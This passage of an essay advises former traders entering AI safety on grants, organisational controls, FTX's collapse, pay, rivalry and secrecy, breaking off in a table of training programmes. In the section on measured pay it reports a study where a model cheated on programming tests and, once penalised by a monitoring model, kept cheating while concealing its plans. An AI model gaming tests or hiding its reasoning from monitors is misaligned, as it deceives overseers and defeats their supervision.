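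He uses figures from venture capital to show why donors who make risky grants need to make many of them. About 4% of venture capital investments return more than ten times their cost. At that rate, a donor who makes five grants has an 82% chance of no big success, compared with 13% for a donor who makes fifty.

A risk-neutral donor would be indifferent between funding fifty equally good long shots and funding any five of them, because the expected value per dollar is the same. One reader of Lewars' article asked why donors shouldn't give everything to the single most promising opportunity. Lewars called this defensible for a donor who can tolerate the risk, but wouldn't recommend it. His better reason for spreading the money is psychological. In his experience, failed grants embarrass donors more than failed investments do, and most would give up after a year of taking such risks. A donor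 with several grants also learns more about their own judgement, although fifty grants may be more than one person can investigate properly.

Lewars also wants donors to define failures and mistakes before they start. If a donor expects 65% of their grants to fail and 65% do, nothing has gone wrong. If 65% did harm or went to dishonest founders, the donor needs to change how they choose grants.

### Two safety decisions

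Suppose a funder with $50 million can give a researcher $150,000 to test a strange idea for detecting deception in AI models. The funder thinks the grant has a 10% chance of producing a method worth $3 million to the field, and otherwise expects nothing from it. The expected value is $300,000, twice the cost. If the true chance is only 4%, the expected value is $120,000, so the mistake costs the funder $30,000 on average.

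The grant is 0.3% of the budget, and its failure wouldn't cause the funder's other grants to fail. The researcher has agreed to spend a year on something that may not work, and the funder can decline to renew. A Kelly bettor would stake about 5% of their wealth at these odds, although the comparison is loose because a grant's benefits don't return to the funder as money. Thirty such grants would have a 96% chance of producing at least one success. The funder should make the grant, provided somebody has checked whether the method could help people build more dangerous systems.

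Now suppose a company is deciding whether to publish the weights of a model that could help someone make a biological weapon. The weights are the numbers that allow anyone to run the model. Publishing them would help researchers and businesses, a benefit of 1 if nothing goes wrong. If someone uses the model in an attack, the harm is 50. The company should publish only if the chance of an attack is below about 2%. At 1%, publishing has an expected value of +0.49, and at 3% it is −0.53.

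The company hasn't made enough releases to tell a 1% risk from a 3% risk. It could also be wrong about the harm, and if the harm were 500 instead of 50, the limit would fall to 0.2%. The company can't recall the weights once people have downloaded them. The victims of an attack would mostly be people who had no say in the decision, and a good record with other releases wouldn't compensate them. A positive expected value based on a guess of 1% is therefore a very weak reason to publish, even though the same kind of calculation was useful for the research grant.

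Holding a model back has downsides too, because people who defend against attacks may need it. But the company can meet much of that need by running the model on its own servers for vetted users, and can cut off access if someone misuses it. It would then learn about the risk while it could still reverse its decision. A competitor may also release something similar anyway, which would reduce the harm that the company's own release adds. But if every company reasons this way, they may all release models that none of them would have released alone.

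On a trading desk, someone other than the trader limits the size of the trader's bets, because a person who has found a favourable bet usually wants to make it larger. An AI company could copy this by giving people whose pay and reputation don't depend on a release the power to stop it.

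## Founding and running an organisation

Trading gives people some practice at running an organisation, but usually very little at setting limits and getting them enforced. Traders work within limits that other people set and enforce, while a founder has to choose the limits and find people willing to enforce them, including against the founder.

### What leaders do, and what traders have practised

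| Task | What a trader has usually practised | What is likely to be new |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring | Interviewing people for a job the firm has already defined | Defining the job, and attracting people without a famous name or trading pay |
| Managing | Teaching interns and new traders; for some, running a desk | Judging work that has no profit figure, and dismissing people |
| Budgets | Deciding how to use capital the firm already has | Raising money, and respecting the conditions donors attach to it |
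| Security | Following strict rules that a security team wrote | Writing the rules and paying for them |
| Decisions during an incident | Cutting a position, stopping a system, telling colleagues at once | Telling outsiders that a mistake may have harmed them |
| Answering to a board | Explaining risks to a manager who can see the trades | Reporting to people who meet a few times a year and depend on what the leader tells them |

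Traders are probably best prepared for handling incidents, because they often have to act before they understand what has gone wrong. They are less prepared for security, which matters a great deal to a safety organisation that tests unreleased models or holds results that could help an attacker. Someone who ran a desk for five years will have practised much more of this than someone who spent two years as a junior trader, so a funder should ask what the person was in charge of.

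### How trading firms protect themselves

A position limit caps how much of an asset a trader or desk may hold. A loss limit requires the desk to reduce or stop trading once it has lost a set amount. Both apply however confident the trader is, which is useful because a trader with a faulty model may be very confident.

Heicklen told McKenzie what happened when her trading course lacked such limits. One of the course's own bots was meant to buy 50 shares in a simulated market, but it never checked whether it had already bought them, so it kept buying. Nobody had the right charts on screen, and only the bot's programmer knew how to turn it off. Three people had to track him down, and the course gave away 75,000 units of play money, far more than usual.

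Her remedy is to limit how much each strategy can lose. If a strategy should never lose more than 500 units, she gives it an account holding only 1,000, even if its programmer is sure the code is safe. She also gives each strategy a separate account, so people can see which one is losing money. She used the mistake to teach students about Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost more than $400 million in under an hour in 2012 because of faulty software.

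McKenzie builds all his systems with a way to shut everything down. His model is the Japanese car factory, where any worker can halt the production line. Heicklen thinks people are often afraid to use a shutdown button, because stopping seems to waste their work and customers may be relying on the system. A firm therefore has to accept in advance that people will sometimes stop things unnecessarily.

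Well-run firms also employ risk staff who don't report to the traders they watch and whose pay doesn't depend on those traders' profits. The British bank Barings collapsed in 1995 after Nick Leeson, a trader in Singapore, hid huge losses in an error account. He could hide them because he also ran the office that settled and recorded his trades.

Reconciliation means comparing the firm's records with independent ones from a bank, broker or exchange. If the desk's records show 10,000 shares and the broker's show 9,400, somebody other than the trader has to find out why. After a serious loss, the people involved reconstruct what they knew and decide what to change. These practices don't work automatically. Two Sigma's staff, for example, had noticed the weaknesses in its models years before the firm dealt with them.

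### From Jane Street to Alameda

Sam Bankman-Fried traded at Jane Street for about three years. In late 2017 he left and started Alameda Research, a cryptocurrency trading firm, with Tara Mac Aulay, who came from the Centre for Effective Altruism. Caroline Ellison left Jane Street to join them in 2018 and later ran Alameda. Gary Wang and Nishad Singh, the senior engineers at FTX, had worked at Google and Facebook.

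Within months, Alameda was losing money and couldn't find about $4 million worth of a cryptocurrency called XRP. Michael Lewis writes in *Going Infinite* (2023) that Bankman-Fried thought the coins had an 80% chance of turning up, so the firm should still count 80% of them as its own. A colleague replied that if the coins never appeared, investors would say the firm had lied to them.

The 80% forecast may have been sensible, and the coins did turn up. But an investor reading the accounts wants to know which assets the firm can locate, and an expected value doesn't show that. Alameda lost several of the people most likely to object to similar decisions when Mac Aulay and a group of colleagues left in April 2018. She later said they left partly because of concerns about risk management and business ethics.

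### Other people's money

Bankman-Fried opened the FTX exchange in 2019. Alameda had traded with money from investors and lenders who expected it to take risks, but FTX held customers' deposits. He promised customers that FTX would keep their money secure and use it only for their cryptocurrency transactions, according to ABC News' *Sam Bankman-Fried's appeal denied by federal court* (2026).

FTX limited risk with software that automatically closed a customer's losing positions before the losses could exceed the collateral. But Wang testified at Bankman-Fried's trial that FTX exempted Alameda from this rule and let it borrow up to $65 billion. Many customers had also sent their dollars to bank accounts that Alameda controlled, and FTX recorded the debt in an obscure internal account. McKenzie thinks this poorly labelled account partly explains why management failed to avert disaster, but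 doesn't think it explains everything that was wrong.

Cryptocurrency prices fell sharply in 2022, and lenders asked Alameda for their money back. Three of Bankman-Fried's deputies testified that he told them to use customers' deposits to cover the shortfalls, according to Protos' *Sam Bankman-Fried needs favor from Trump after failed appeal*. He also spent customers' money on property, political donations and investments.

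On 2 November, the news site CoinDesk reported that much of Alameda's wealth was in a token that FTX had created. The rival exchange Binance announced that it would sell its holding of the token, and FTX's customers rushed to withdraw their deposits. FTX halted withdrawals on 8 November. Binance agreed to buy the exchange but backed out the next day, and FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November.

### What the new management found

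John Ray, who took over as chief executive of FTX, had overseen the bankruptcy of the energy company Enron, but said he had never seen such a "complete failure" of corporate control (Chapman, 2022, *FTX’s new CEO worked on Enron’s bankruptcy*). His team appointed an independent board chaired by a former federal judge, according to his written testimony to the House Financial Services Committee (2022).

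Ray's team published its first report on FTX's missing controls in April 2023. Daniel (2023) wrote in Fortune that executives had laughed about losing track of millions of dollars and had cracked down on people who pointed out problems. The cryptocurrency news site The Block highlighted the finding that Alameda "often had difficulty understanding what its positions were". FTX had almost no defences against hackers and little expertise in finance. Ray's team blamed "hubris, incompetence, and greed" in the small group that controlled the company, according to Crowdfund Insider's *First Interim Report on FTX Failure*.

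The bankruptcy team's finding about Alameda's positions is hard to dismiss, even though such a team may sue its predecessors and so has reasons to make them look bad. Bankman-Fried himself had written to colleagues that Alameda sometimes found $50 million it had lost track of.

### Convictions, appeals and repayments

In November 2023, a jury convicted Bankman-Fried of two counts of fraud and five of conspiracy. Judge Lewis Kaplan sentenced him to 25 years in prison the following March and ordered him to forfeit $11 billion. Kaplan put customers' losses at about $8 billion, investors' at $1.7 billion and lenders' at $1.3 billion, according to *Appeals court upholds FTX co-founder Sam Bankman-Fried’s fraud conviction* (Associated Press, 2026). Ellison, Wang and Singh pleaded guilty and testified against him, and Ellison has since served a prison sentence.

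Bankman-Fried argued on appeal that Kaplan should have let him show the jury that FTX had enough assets to repay everyone eventually. The appeals court rejected this in June 2026, ruling that the fraud happened as soon as he moved customers' money to Alameda, however strongly he believed he could return it. On 10 September he asked the Supreme Court to review the ruling and the forfeiture. The Supreme Court accepts very few such cases. The government's response is due on 16 November, according to EconoTimes' *Bankman-Fried’s $11.02 Billion Forfeiture Stands Apart From FTX Payouts* (2026). He has also asked President Trump for a pardon, but Protos reports that the White House has publicly declined to give one.

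His petition claims that customers "now have been repaid, with substantial interest", as quoted in The Block's *Sam Bankman-Fried asks Supreme Court to overturn fraud conviction* (2026). This is partly true. The bankruptcy estate has distributed about $10 billion, and FTX (2026) announced a fifth payment of roughly $900 million for 31 July. Customers with accepted claims have received 105% of what they were owed, and general creditors 103%, according to iProUP's *Netflix estrena una serie sobre FTX*. Other claims are still under review.

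However, the estate values these claims at November 2022 prices. A customer with one bitcoin on the exchange had a claim of about $16,900, 105% of which is roughly $17,700, but bitcoin passed $100,000 in December 2024. Part of the recovery was luck, because FTX had put $500 million into Anthropic and the estate sold that stake in 2024 for about $1.3 billion.

The court's reasoning also matters to people running honest organisations. Suppose a donor gave a safety group $200,000 restricted to work on biological risks, and another grant arrives late. The group's director might borrow from the $200,000 to pay salaries, fully expecting to put the money back. This is far less serious than what happened at FTX, but the director would still be taking a risk that the donor never accepted, and should ask the donor first.

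### What happened to safety organisations

The staff of the FTX Future Fund resigned on 10 November 2022, warning that the fund probably couldn't honour many of the grants it had promised. Some grantees had already hired people or left jobs. Open Philanthropy invited groups that had lost money to apply for help, but paused most new commitments in the same areas while it worked out how much to raise its standards. Groups with no connection to FTX therefore found it harder to raise money too.

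Money that a group had already received wasn't safe either, because a bankruptcy estate can often reclaim gifts that an insolvent company made. Suppose a group had received $800,000 from FTX and spent $500,000 of it on salaries. If the estate demanded the whole sum, the group would have $300,000 to repay it with and could go bankrupt, even if it had done nothing wrong.

The Alignment Research Center said it would return its $1.25 million grant. The estate also asked the Center for AI Safety to account for $6.5 million. Effective Ventures, the charity that then housed 80,000 Hours and the Centre for Effective Altruism, agreed to hand over all $26.8 million it had received from FTX in 2022.

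Effective Ventures made the largest changes. Nick Beckstead, who had run the Future Fund, and William MacAskill, who had advised it, later left the charity's board. The charity also decided to turn its projects into separate organisations. While they shared one legal entity, a claim against any of them could threaten them all.

These reforms were incomplete. A law firm hired by Effective Ventures found no evidence that the charity's staff had known about the fraud, but the charity published only a short summary. Time magazine reported in 2023 that people who left Alameda had warned leading effective altruists about Bankman-Fried years earlier. A full public review of what became of those warnings would have been closer to what a good trading firm does after a loss. AI safety also still gets most of its philanthropic money from one funder, so many groups remain exposed to that funder's troubles.

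### Was trading to blame?

Some of what traders learn could be dangerous in a founder. They get used to acting on rough answers, taking any bet with a positive expected value, and accepting that good decisions sometimes lose money. Someone who brings these habits to a company that holds deposits may start to treat the deposits as capital. Bankman-Fried's reasoning about the missing XRP fits this, as does his argument for risk-neutral giving. At the sentencing, Kaplan said Bankman-Fried had made "a very bad bet about the likelihood of getting caught", according to The Spokesman-Review's *Sam Bankman-Fried loses bid to overturn crypto fraud conviction*.

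But Jane Street has trained many traders, and hardly any have committed fraud. Wang and Singh, both engineers, took part in the fraud without that training. If trading habits were the main cause, similar cases should be much more common among former traders.

FTX also abandoned much of what good trading firms do. It exempted its biggest borrower from its limits, kept poor records and punished people who raised problems. These failures probably explain how the losses grew so large before anyone outside noticed. With daily reconciliation and independent risk staff, someone would have seen the first missing billion and had the authority to object. The failures don't explain why Bankman-Fried wanted the money or lied about it.

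Dishonesty is a simpler explanation for Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud at FTX than anything he learned on a trading desk. Caroline Ellison testified that he thought utilitarians couldn't justify rules such as "don't lie" and "don't steal", a view he could have held in any profession. He also worked in a new industry with little regulation, where investors gave him billions without insisting on a proper board. Frauds at companies with no traders, such as the blood-testing company Theranos, had similar features.

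Dishonesty is therefore the best explanation of Bankman-Fried's crime, and the lack of controls best explains why it grew so large. Trading may have added to his appetite for risk, but the evidence for this is much weaker. Even at a good firm, a junior trader sees the limits on a screen but rarely the people who check the accounts overnight, and could easily leave thinking that a trading firm consists mainly of good bets. Bankman-Fried seems to have had this misunderstanding when he was running Alameda in 2018, so an honest trader who starts an organisation could have it too.

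### The case for traders as founders

The trader who joined MATS sees a lack of organisations as the field's main constraint and thinks people from top trading firms should found more of them. Good traders are used to working independently and under pressure. The trader advises people who are stronger technically than as managers to look at existing organisations instead.

Even if thousands of people already work on AI safety, one more can add more than a tiny fraction of the total. The trader points out that this is possible because individual contributions needn't add up to the group's. If a project needs a founder, an engineer and a donor to succeed, each of the three makes the difference between success and failure. This is correct, but by the same reasoning, a new founder only makes a project happen a month sooner if somebody else would have started it a month later.

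The trader guesses that 20 to 40 of about 400 attempts a year are somewhat successful, in a field of perhaps 1,000 to 5,000 people. Even if that is right, a success rate of 5–10% doesn't show that founders are scarce.

Incubators, which select and train founders, provide some independent evidence. MATS reports that one in ten of its earlier participants founded a safety organisation, and it has added a founders' programme this autumn, presumably because it also sees a shortage. Catalyze Impact, an AI safety incubator, introduced 11 new organisations from its programme in the winter of 2024–25. Neither figure measures whether the organisations are useful, which is much harder to achieve than starting one.

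Charity Entrepreneurship, which incubates mostly health and animal charities, reports that about two in five of its charities do as well as the best in their field, and one in five shuts down within a few years. That success rate is far higher than the trader's guess, but the incubator chooses its founders from a very large pool of applicants and gives them researched ideas to work on. Its results suggest that selection and support can matter a great deal and that founders can succeed without previous experience of the field, but they don't show that traders do better than teachers or engineers.

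It would take years to find out whether trading experience helps founders succeed. Suppose an ordinary attempt succeeds 7.5% of the time, the middle of the trader's range, and 20 former traders each start an organisation. Even if trading experience makes no difference, there is a 19% chance that three or more will succeed. If it doubles their chances, that probability rises to only about 60%. Three successes would therefore give a funder only weak evidence that trading experience helps.

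People remember FTX because it failed so badly, so it isn't a good reason to reject former traders as founders either. GiveWell's founders also came from finance, and their organisation has lasted almost twenty years. But in late 2007 Karnofsky promoted GiveWell on internet forums under false names. When this came out, the board demoted him and fined him $5,000. His offence was far smaller than Bankman-Fried's, but GiveWell's board was willing to punish a founder in the organisation's first year.

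A funder considering a former trader should therefore ask whether they would accept a board like that and what happened the last time somebody at work told them to stop. The funder can also make the first payment conditional on a few basic controls.

### Controls for the first year

Even an organisation with five staff can afford most of these. The amounts and intervals are only starting points.

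- **Payments:** two people approve anything above $5,000, including payments to the founder.
- **Accounts:** each month, someone who can't make payments compares the records with the bank statements and sends any differences to a board member.
- **Restricted money:** the records show separately what each donor gave and what it may pay for, and nobody borrows from one grant to cover another.
- **Reserves:** the organisation keeps six months of costs in cash and doesn't promise salaries out of grants that haven't arrived.
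- **Board:** most members are neither staff, relatives nor major donors. The board can dismiss the founder, and staff can contact a named member directly.
- **Security:** each person can open only the files they need, departing staff lose access the same day, and at least two people can operate every important system.
- **Stopping:** any employee can halt an experiment that looks dangerous without asking permission, and the staff test the shutdown procedure twice a year.
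- **Reviews:** within two weeks of a serious mistake or near miss, someone who wasn't responsible for it writes down what happened and what will change, and the board reads it.

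## Leaving behind finance habits about pay, rivalry and secrecy

Trading firms have good reasons to pay by results, encourage competition and keep secrets, but most of those reasons depend on profit, so a former trader who brings these habits to a safety organisation can easily do harm. For example, an employee with the power to halt a dangerous experiment may hesitate if halting it would lose them a bonus, put them behind a colleague or expose a mistake.

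### Pay tied to a measured result

A trading firm's goal is profit, so a desk's profit measures its contribution fairly directly. Traders who receive a share of that profit have a reason to find better trades, cut costs and drop strategies that no longer work. According to the Astral Codex Ten review of Lebron's book, aligning pay with results is easiest when performance is easy to measure and comes directly from a person's own work, as with a hedge fund's portfolio manager.

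Even hedge funds struggle to keep performance fees from encouraging gambling. Some try to discourage it with a high-water mark, which means the manager earns no performance fee until the fund regains its earlier peak. A fund that has fallen from $1 billion to $700 million must gain 43% first. But the manager can close the fund, return the $700 million to investors and start a new one with no losses to recover.

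Safety organisations want to reduce risk, which nobody can measure directly, so they track stand-ins such as papers, benchmark scores and grants won. A researcher can improve these without making any AI system safer, for example by splitting one finding into three papers, tuning a model to the questions in a benchmark, or proposing whatever funders currently like.

In 2025, OpenAI researchers described an example from training a model on programming tasks. The model sometimes cheated by making the tests pass without solving the problem. A second model read the reasoning the first wrote before answering and flagged any plans to cheat. When the researchers penalised those plans during training, the second model flagged fewer of them, but the first still cheated and wrote its plans down less openly. The researchers were looking for this effect and warned against such training. A manager who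 paid a bonus for fewer flags would have rewarded staff for making the model harder to supervise.

Paying people by measured results can still work when the measure is close to the goal. A company that pays outsiders for each serious security flaw they find gets roughly what it wants, provided someone checks that the flaws are serious. For most research, it is safer to pay a salary and judge the work by reading it carefully. Former traders who took pride in their profit figures may find this uncomfortable at first and start judging themselves by citation counts instead.

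### Shares in AI companies

Lebron's solution to the conflict between managers and investors is to make everybody an owner. AI companies do something similar by paying staff partly in shares, where trading firms would pay a cash bonus. Johnny Ho of Perplexity told Bloomberg (republished by Advisor Perspectives) that his company pays base salaries of $200,000 and uses equity to make up some of the gap with finance pay. Equity is reasonable for someone who builds products, but it creates a conflict of interest for someone who judges whether a model is safe to release.

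An evaluator with $5 million in shares would lose $200,000 by advising a company to delay a release if that advice lowered the share price by 4%. If the evaluator has pledged 80% of the shares to charity, the charities lose $160,000 of that and the evaluator loses $40,000. Someone who believes that those charities save lives may mind their loss more than a personal one. The pledge therefore makes the evaluator's motives less selfish but doesn't make the judgement independent. Even an honest evaluator can be affected, since people who stand to lose money find reassuring arguments easier to believe.

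If AI companies paid safety staff entirely in cash, as some people in AI safety think they should, some staff might switch to making the models more capable. Cash doesn't grow with the company, so if the shares rose as much as Anthropic's have, safety staff would end up far poorer than colleagues who do that work.

Selling shares also reduces the conflict. Lebron's reviewer advises employees of listed companies to sell their shares as soon as they receive them, because layoffs tend to come when the share price is low. Many of Anthropic's employees can't do that yet. A former trader could try to offset the exposure by betting against AI shares, but an evaluator who bet too much would profit from bad news about a model, and trading on unpublished test results could be illegal.

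Organisations that evaluate AI companies have to manage the same problem. METR's policy is to reduce conflicts of interest where possible and disclose the rest in its reports on companies. It relies on donations and accepts no payment for its risk assessments, although companies including Anthropic and OpenAI give it free access to their models. This is much better than taking fees, but METR still depends on the companies for continued access.

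Among funders, the conflict is clearest at the OpenAI Foundation, a grantmaking charity that controls OpenAI and owns a large stake in it. The attorneys general of California and Delaware approved this arrangement in October 2025 with oversight conditions, but acknowledged concerns about conflicts of interest and the board's independence, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 billion OpenAI Foundation has other nonprofits on edge*. OpenAI says that keeping the shares lets the foundation's giving grow with the company. That may be true, but a grantee whose research hurt OpenAI's business would also make its funder poorer.

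Other funders have relied on disclosure. Open Philanthropy published its staff's relationships with grantees until August 2017, then disclosed them only internally by default. Karnofsky, whose wife is Anthropic's president, has written that he regularly opens meetings by mentioning this conflict of interest. Listeners can then take it into account, though they have to guess how much weight to give it.

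Donors who work at AI companies may also influence the field without intending to. *EA as a Moloch nobody chose* argues that Anthropic's employees share information, friends, advisers and a financial interest in the company, so their donations will probably favour similar kinds of safety work. It accepts that thousands of people will have diverse views, and that some may even fund groups campaigning to pause AI development. Nobody can check the prediction properly until these employees have given away much more of their money.

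### Rivalry

Rivalry makes sense in trading because firms compete for the same profits and comparing desks helps a firm decide where to put its capital. But rankings affect how much risk people take, even when no reward or penalty depends on rank.

In *Rankings and Risk‐Taking in the Finance Industry*, Kirchler, Lindner and Weitzel (2018) studied how rankings affect risk-taking among 657 finance professionals and 432 students. Their 2016 draft describes an experiment with 204 of the professionals, who had worked in finance for 11 years on average. They played in groups of six. Each started with €90 and, in each of eight rounds, divided their money between a safe asset that returned 1.5% and a risky one that returned 3.6% on average, with a standard deviation of 15.9%. They could also borrow to invest up to twice their money in the risky asset. One in five participants received their final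 balance.

Some groups saw no ranking. Others saw an anonymous table of everyone's wealth after each round, but their rank did not affect their pay. In a third set of groups, the top three in the final ranking shared the group's money and the bottom three received nothing.

| Treatment | Professionals | Average share in the risky asset |
|---|---|---|
| No ranking | 48 | 87.8% |
| Ranking with no effect on pay | 84 | 104.1% |
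| Ranking that decided pay | 72 | 110.8% |

The difference between the last two rows could easily be due to chance, so the ranking alone may explain most of the effect. People who saw that they ranked first put about 95% into the risky asset, about the same as leaders who couldn't see their rank. Those in the bottom three put in 116–120%, roughly 30 percentage points more than people in the same positions who saw no ranking. Each step down the ranking added about 5.7 points. Students didn't respond to the unpaid ranking, and in the published version they responded only when rank affected pay.

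Taking more risk wasn't necessarily a mistake in this game, because the risky asset paid more on average. Putting an extra 30% in it raised the expected return by about 0.6 percentage points a round and the standard deviation by 4.8 points. Kirchler, Lindner and Weitzel (2020), in *Delegated investment decisions and rankings*, removed this complication in a later experiment by giving 805 professionals two options worth the same on average. They could take a certain $2.25 or a gamble with a 75% chance of winning $9 and a 25% chance of losing $18. Only winning the gamble would move someone up the rankings.

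The researchers assigned the starting ranks at random, and many of the professionals were investing for real clients who had put in their own money and agreed to bear any losses. Professionals near the bottom still took more risk, as much with clients' money as with their own. Making the clients more visible didn't change this. Tentative evidence suggested that a flat fee weakened the effect.

The sums were small, and the participants came from many parts of finance, so traders at quantitative firms may behave differently. The experiments also can't show whether finance makes people competitive or attracts competitive people. In a survey for the 2020 paper, finance professionals cared more about outperforming others than academics or the general public did, and almost as much as professional athletes.

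A safety organisation that ranks its researchers by results could therefore push those at the bottom to gamble. Trying a strange idea does little harm, but announcing a weak result or publishing a dangerous method to get attention is worse. Hiding the names may not help much, since the professionals reacted to an anonymous ranking. *Social Status and Risk-Taking in Investment Decisions* (Lindner, Kirchler and colleagues, 2019) also found that publicly naming winners or losers made little difference to professionals. AI companies that fall behind may face similar pressure to skip safety tests, although experiments on individuals are only weak evidence about companies.

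Competition is more useful when people compete to find flaws. A research leader could ask two teams to break the same safety method and credit whoever finds the most serious flaw.

### Secrecy

A profitable trading strategy usually loses value as more people use it. If one firm notices that a share is ten cents too cheap, it can buy quietly, but if nine rivals also notice, their buying soon pushes the price up. Lebron thinks a trader should be able to explain a good edge in five minutes, so a departing employee can easily take it with them. Trading firms therefore use non-compete agreements to stop former staff from joining a rival for a time. Ho thinks the firms are becoming "more and more secretive".

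Imitation can also make a strategy riskier. Other firms had copied the trades of Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund that collapsed in 1998. When the fund had to close its positions, many other firms held the same ones, so there were too few buyers.

Most safety findings are more useful when shared. If one company discovers how to stop its models from helping with cyberattacks, the public is safer if every other company does the same. Outsiders can also find mistakes the discoverers missed. Failures are worth publishing too. If ten groups each spend three months on the same dead end because none of them reports it, the field loses 27 months of work that a short note from the first group could have saved.

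Safety researchers sometimes have good reason to keep information private. Researchers who find that a model can help someone make a biological weapon may need to warn the public without publishing the prompts that worked. Someone who finds a way around a model's safeguards should normally tell the company first, so it can fix the problem before attackers learn about it. Evaluators also keep some test questions private, because a test is meaningless for a model that was trained on the answers.

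Evaluators also learn companies' secrets. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. METR shares its own methods and tasks more widely among its staff, and eventually publishes much of this work.

METR warns its staff about some mistakes that a former trader could easily make. One is forecasting on public prediction markets about subjects on which they may have inside knowledge. A trader used to betting on their opinions might reveal a secret, or profit from it, with one small bet. Another is confirming that METR doesn't have access to a particular model, because people can then work out which ones it does have.

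Former traders are used to guarding information, so they may handle such secrets well. They are more likely to err by keeping quiet by default. Before withholding a result, a researcher should be able to name who might misuse it and how. Avoiding embarrassment to the organisation or stopping a rival group from winning a grant is a poor reason for secrecy.

### Does finance make people less honest?

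Outsiders can't check a secret result, so they have to trust the people who produced it. Two studies in *Nature* tested whether bankers become less honest when they think about their work, and got different results.

In *Business culture and dishonesty in the banking industry*, Cohn, Fehr and Maréchal (2014) recruited 128 employees of a large international bank and 80 from other banks. They asked some about their jobs and the others about their leisure time, then had each person toss a coin ten times in private and report the results. A winning toss could earn $20, but participants got the money only if they did at least as well as a randomly chosen colleague, as Collins explains in *Bankers are more honest than the rest of us*. The task therefore included some rivalry as well as a reason to lie.

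At the large bank, employees who had answered questions about leisure reported winning 51.6% of their coin tosses, which is consistent with honesty. Those who had answered questions about work reported winning 58.2%, according to Scientific American's *Banking Culture Primes People to Cheat*. If the coins were fair, the second group reported about one in six losing tosses as wins. Among 133 people from other industries, a reminder of work made no such difference. Cohn and colleagues thought the banks' culture was probably responsible, but warned that their sample couldn't represent the whole industry.

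*Heterogeneity in banker culture and its influence on dishonesty* (Rahwan, Yoeli and Fasolo, 2019) repeated the task with 1,282 people, including 620 bankers in the Asia-Pacific region and 148 in the Middle East. The bankers showed some dishonesty, but reminding them of their work didn't significantly increase it.

This doesn't show that the first result was wrong. *After 2008 the reputation of bankers took a nosedive* (Rahwan and Fasolo, 2019) reports that the team approached 27 financial institutions, including 14 investment banks, but only two commercial banks agreed to take part. Banks that feared a bad result had a reason to refuse. The first study's main sample also included traders and investment managers, whose work may differ a lot from commercial banking.

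The studies support only the conclusion that reminding bankers of their work made some of them less honest in one set of banks and had no clear effect in another. Neither study followed people through a career, so they don't show that working in finance makes anyone less honest. They also weren't designed to test quantitative trading firms.

Other experiments make it even harder to generalize about honesty in finance. *Bad bankers no more* (Huber and Huber, 2020) asked 415 finance professionals to report one of two numbers when telling the truth cost them money. They were more honest when the instructions described a financial situation than when the instructions were abstract. Students showed no such difference.

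Finance may also attract less trustworthy people. *Financial industry often employs untrustworthy employees* (Johannes Gutenberg University Mainz, 2020) reports a study in which 265 economics students played a game. One player could send up to €8 to another, the researchers tripled it, and the second player chose how much to return. By this measure, students who planned to work in finance were 30% less trustworthy than the others, and a survey six or seven years later found that the less trustworthy students had gone into finance. But the researchers also say that only 4% of employees leave finance for another industry, so someone who applies to a safety organisation is already unusual. An employer would learn more from the applicant's former colleagues than from an average for the profession.

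### Habits worth keeping

Finance firms also differ in how they treat mistakes and criticism. Heicklen credits Jane Street with teaching her to be loud about her mistakes, while Two Sigma took years to fix weaknesses that its staff had noticed, and FTX punished people who raised problems. These are individual cases, and nobody seems to have compared trading firms systematically. But the differences are a good reason to ask candidates what happened on their own desk when a junior person disagreed with a senior one.

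Plain disagreement is especially useful in safety work, where there is no market price to settle an argument. Two traders who value a share differently can state their prices and trade. Similarly, two safety researchers can each give a probability that a method will work on a new model, then agree on a test. New colleagues may hear this as an attack, so former traders should first explain the custom and invite challenges to their own estimates.

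Traders also learn to admit errors quickly, because a bad position can keep losing money until somebody closes it. A mistaken safety result can also do more harm over time, as other researchers build on it and companies may rely on it. Correcting the result publicly and promptly helps them more than publishing a better paper a year later.

Stopping a failed project is often harder in safety than in trading. Traders expect even good strategies to become less profitable as competitors discover them, so ending one needn't be embarrassing. A safety project can continue for as long as a funder pays for it. Lebron partly credits the long success of Bell Labs, AT&T's research laboratory, to a culture that embraced failure. A safety organisation could copy this by guaranteeing six months' pay to researchers who close their own projects, so that they have time to find better ones.

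His reviewer cautions that some scientific problems were solved only because one person irrationally refused to give up. A researcher should therefore check whether a project has failed a fair test or has only gone a long time without a result. Traders often drop the project in either case, because money tied up in a slow idea could be earning a profit elsewhere. In safety research, a slow idea may deserve another year if it addresses an important problem that nobody else is working on.

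## Moving from a trading firm into a safety role

Traders can find out how they cope with slow research before giving up their jobs, because the early steps of the move take only evenings and weekends. The trader who joined MATS estimates that it takes about 30 hours to become properly informed about AI risk, perhaps 60 more to do something substantial, such as a small project, and 6 to 12 months to seriously test working in the field. These estimates come from one person, who got into a programme that rejects most applicants. But the order makes sense, because each step takes longer than the one before and the trader can stop after any of them.

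### The first 90 hours

At five hours a week, the reading and the project would take about four months alongside a trading job and require little money. A trader could spend half of the first 30 hours on an introductory course and the rest reading about two or three problems and talking to people who work on them. The trader who joined MATS recommends finding out who is already working on a problem, to avoid duplicating their work. They also suggest asking acquaintances at AI companies for their opinions, because outsiders know much less about what is happening inside.

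The project should resemble the job the trader wants. A future researcher could reproduce a published result, a future grantmaker could write recommendations on three small organisations, and a future founder could interview ten people who might use the planned organisation's work. Sixty hours is long enough for the trader to find out whether they enjoy the work and to produce something that somebody in the field can criticise. It is too short to prove that they are ready for the job, since reproducing a typical machine-learning paper can take a few hundred hours.

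A relevant project also helps with applications. In summer 2026, MATS scored applicants for empirical research on research skills (50%), technical skills (35%) and soft skills (15%), according to *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?*, MATS's unsigned analysis of its application data. MATS multiplied the research score by 1 for directly relevant experience, 0.85 for adjacent experience and 0.6 for distant experience. An applicant with 8 out of 10 on everything before this adjustment would score 8 overall with directly relevant experience, 7.4 with adjacent experience and 6.4 with distant experience. MATS has since changed its process, but a trader would probably still lose marks for less relevant experience.

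In *My experience applying to MATS 6.0*, an applicant with a machine-learning background also reports that mentors asked mostly about two relevant research projects and showed little interest in software engineering experience. According to MATS (2026), in a summary of the same analysis, references from AI safety organisations carried more weight than other kinds. Few traders have such a reference, so a researcher who has read the trader's project closely could be a very useful contact.

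### Training programmes

Several programmes pay people to do safety research for a few months under a mentor. The table compares MATS, Anthropic's fellowship and Astra, a fellowship at the Constellation research centre in Berkeley.

| Programme | Length | Pay | Entry requirements | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, winter 2027 | 12 weeks | $19,200, plus housing, meals and travel | Strong reasoning and research potential; machine-learning experience optional | 5.7% in summer 2026 |
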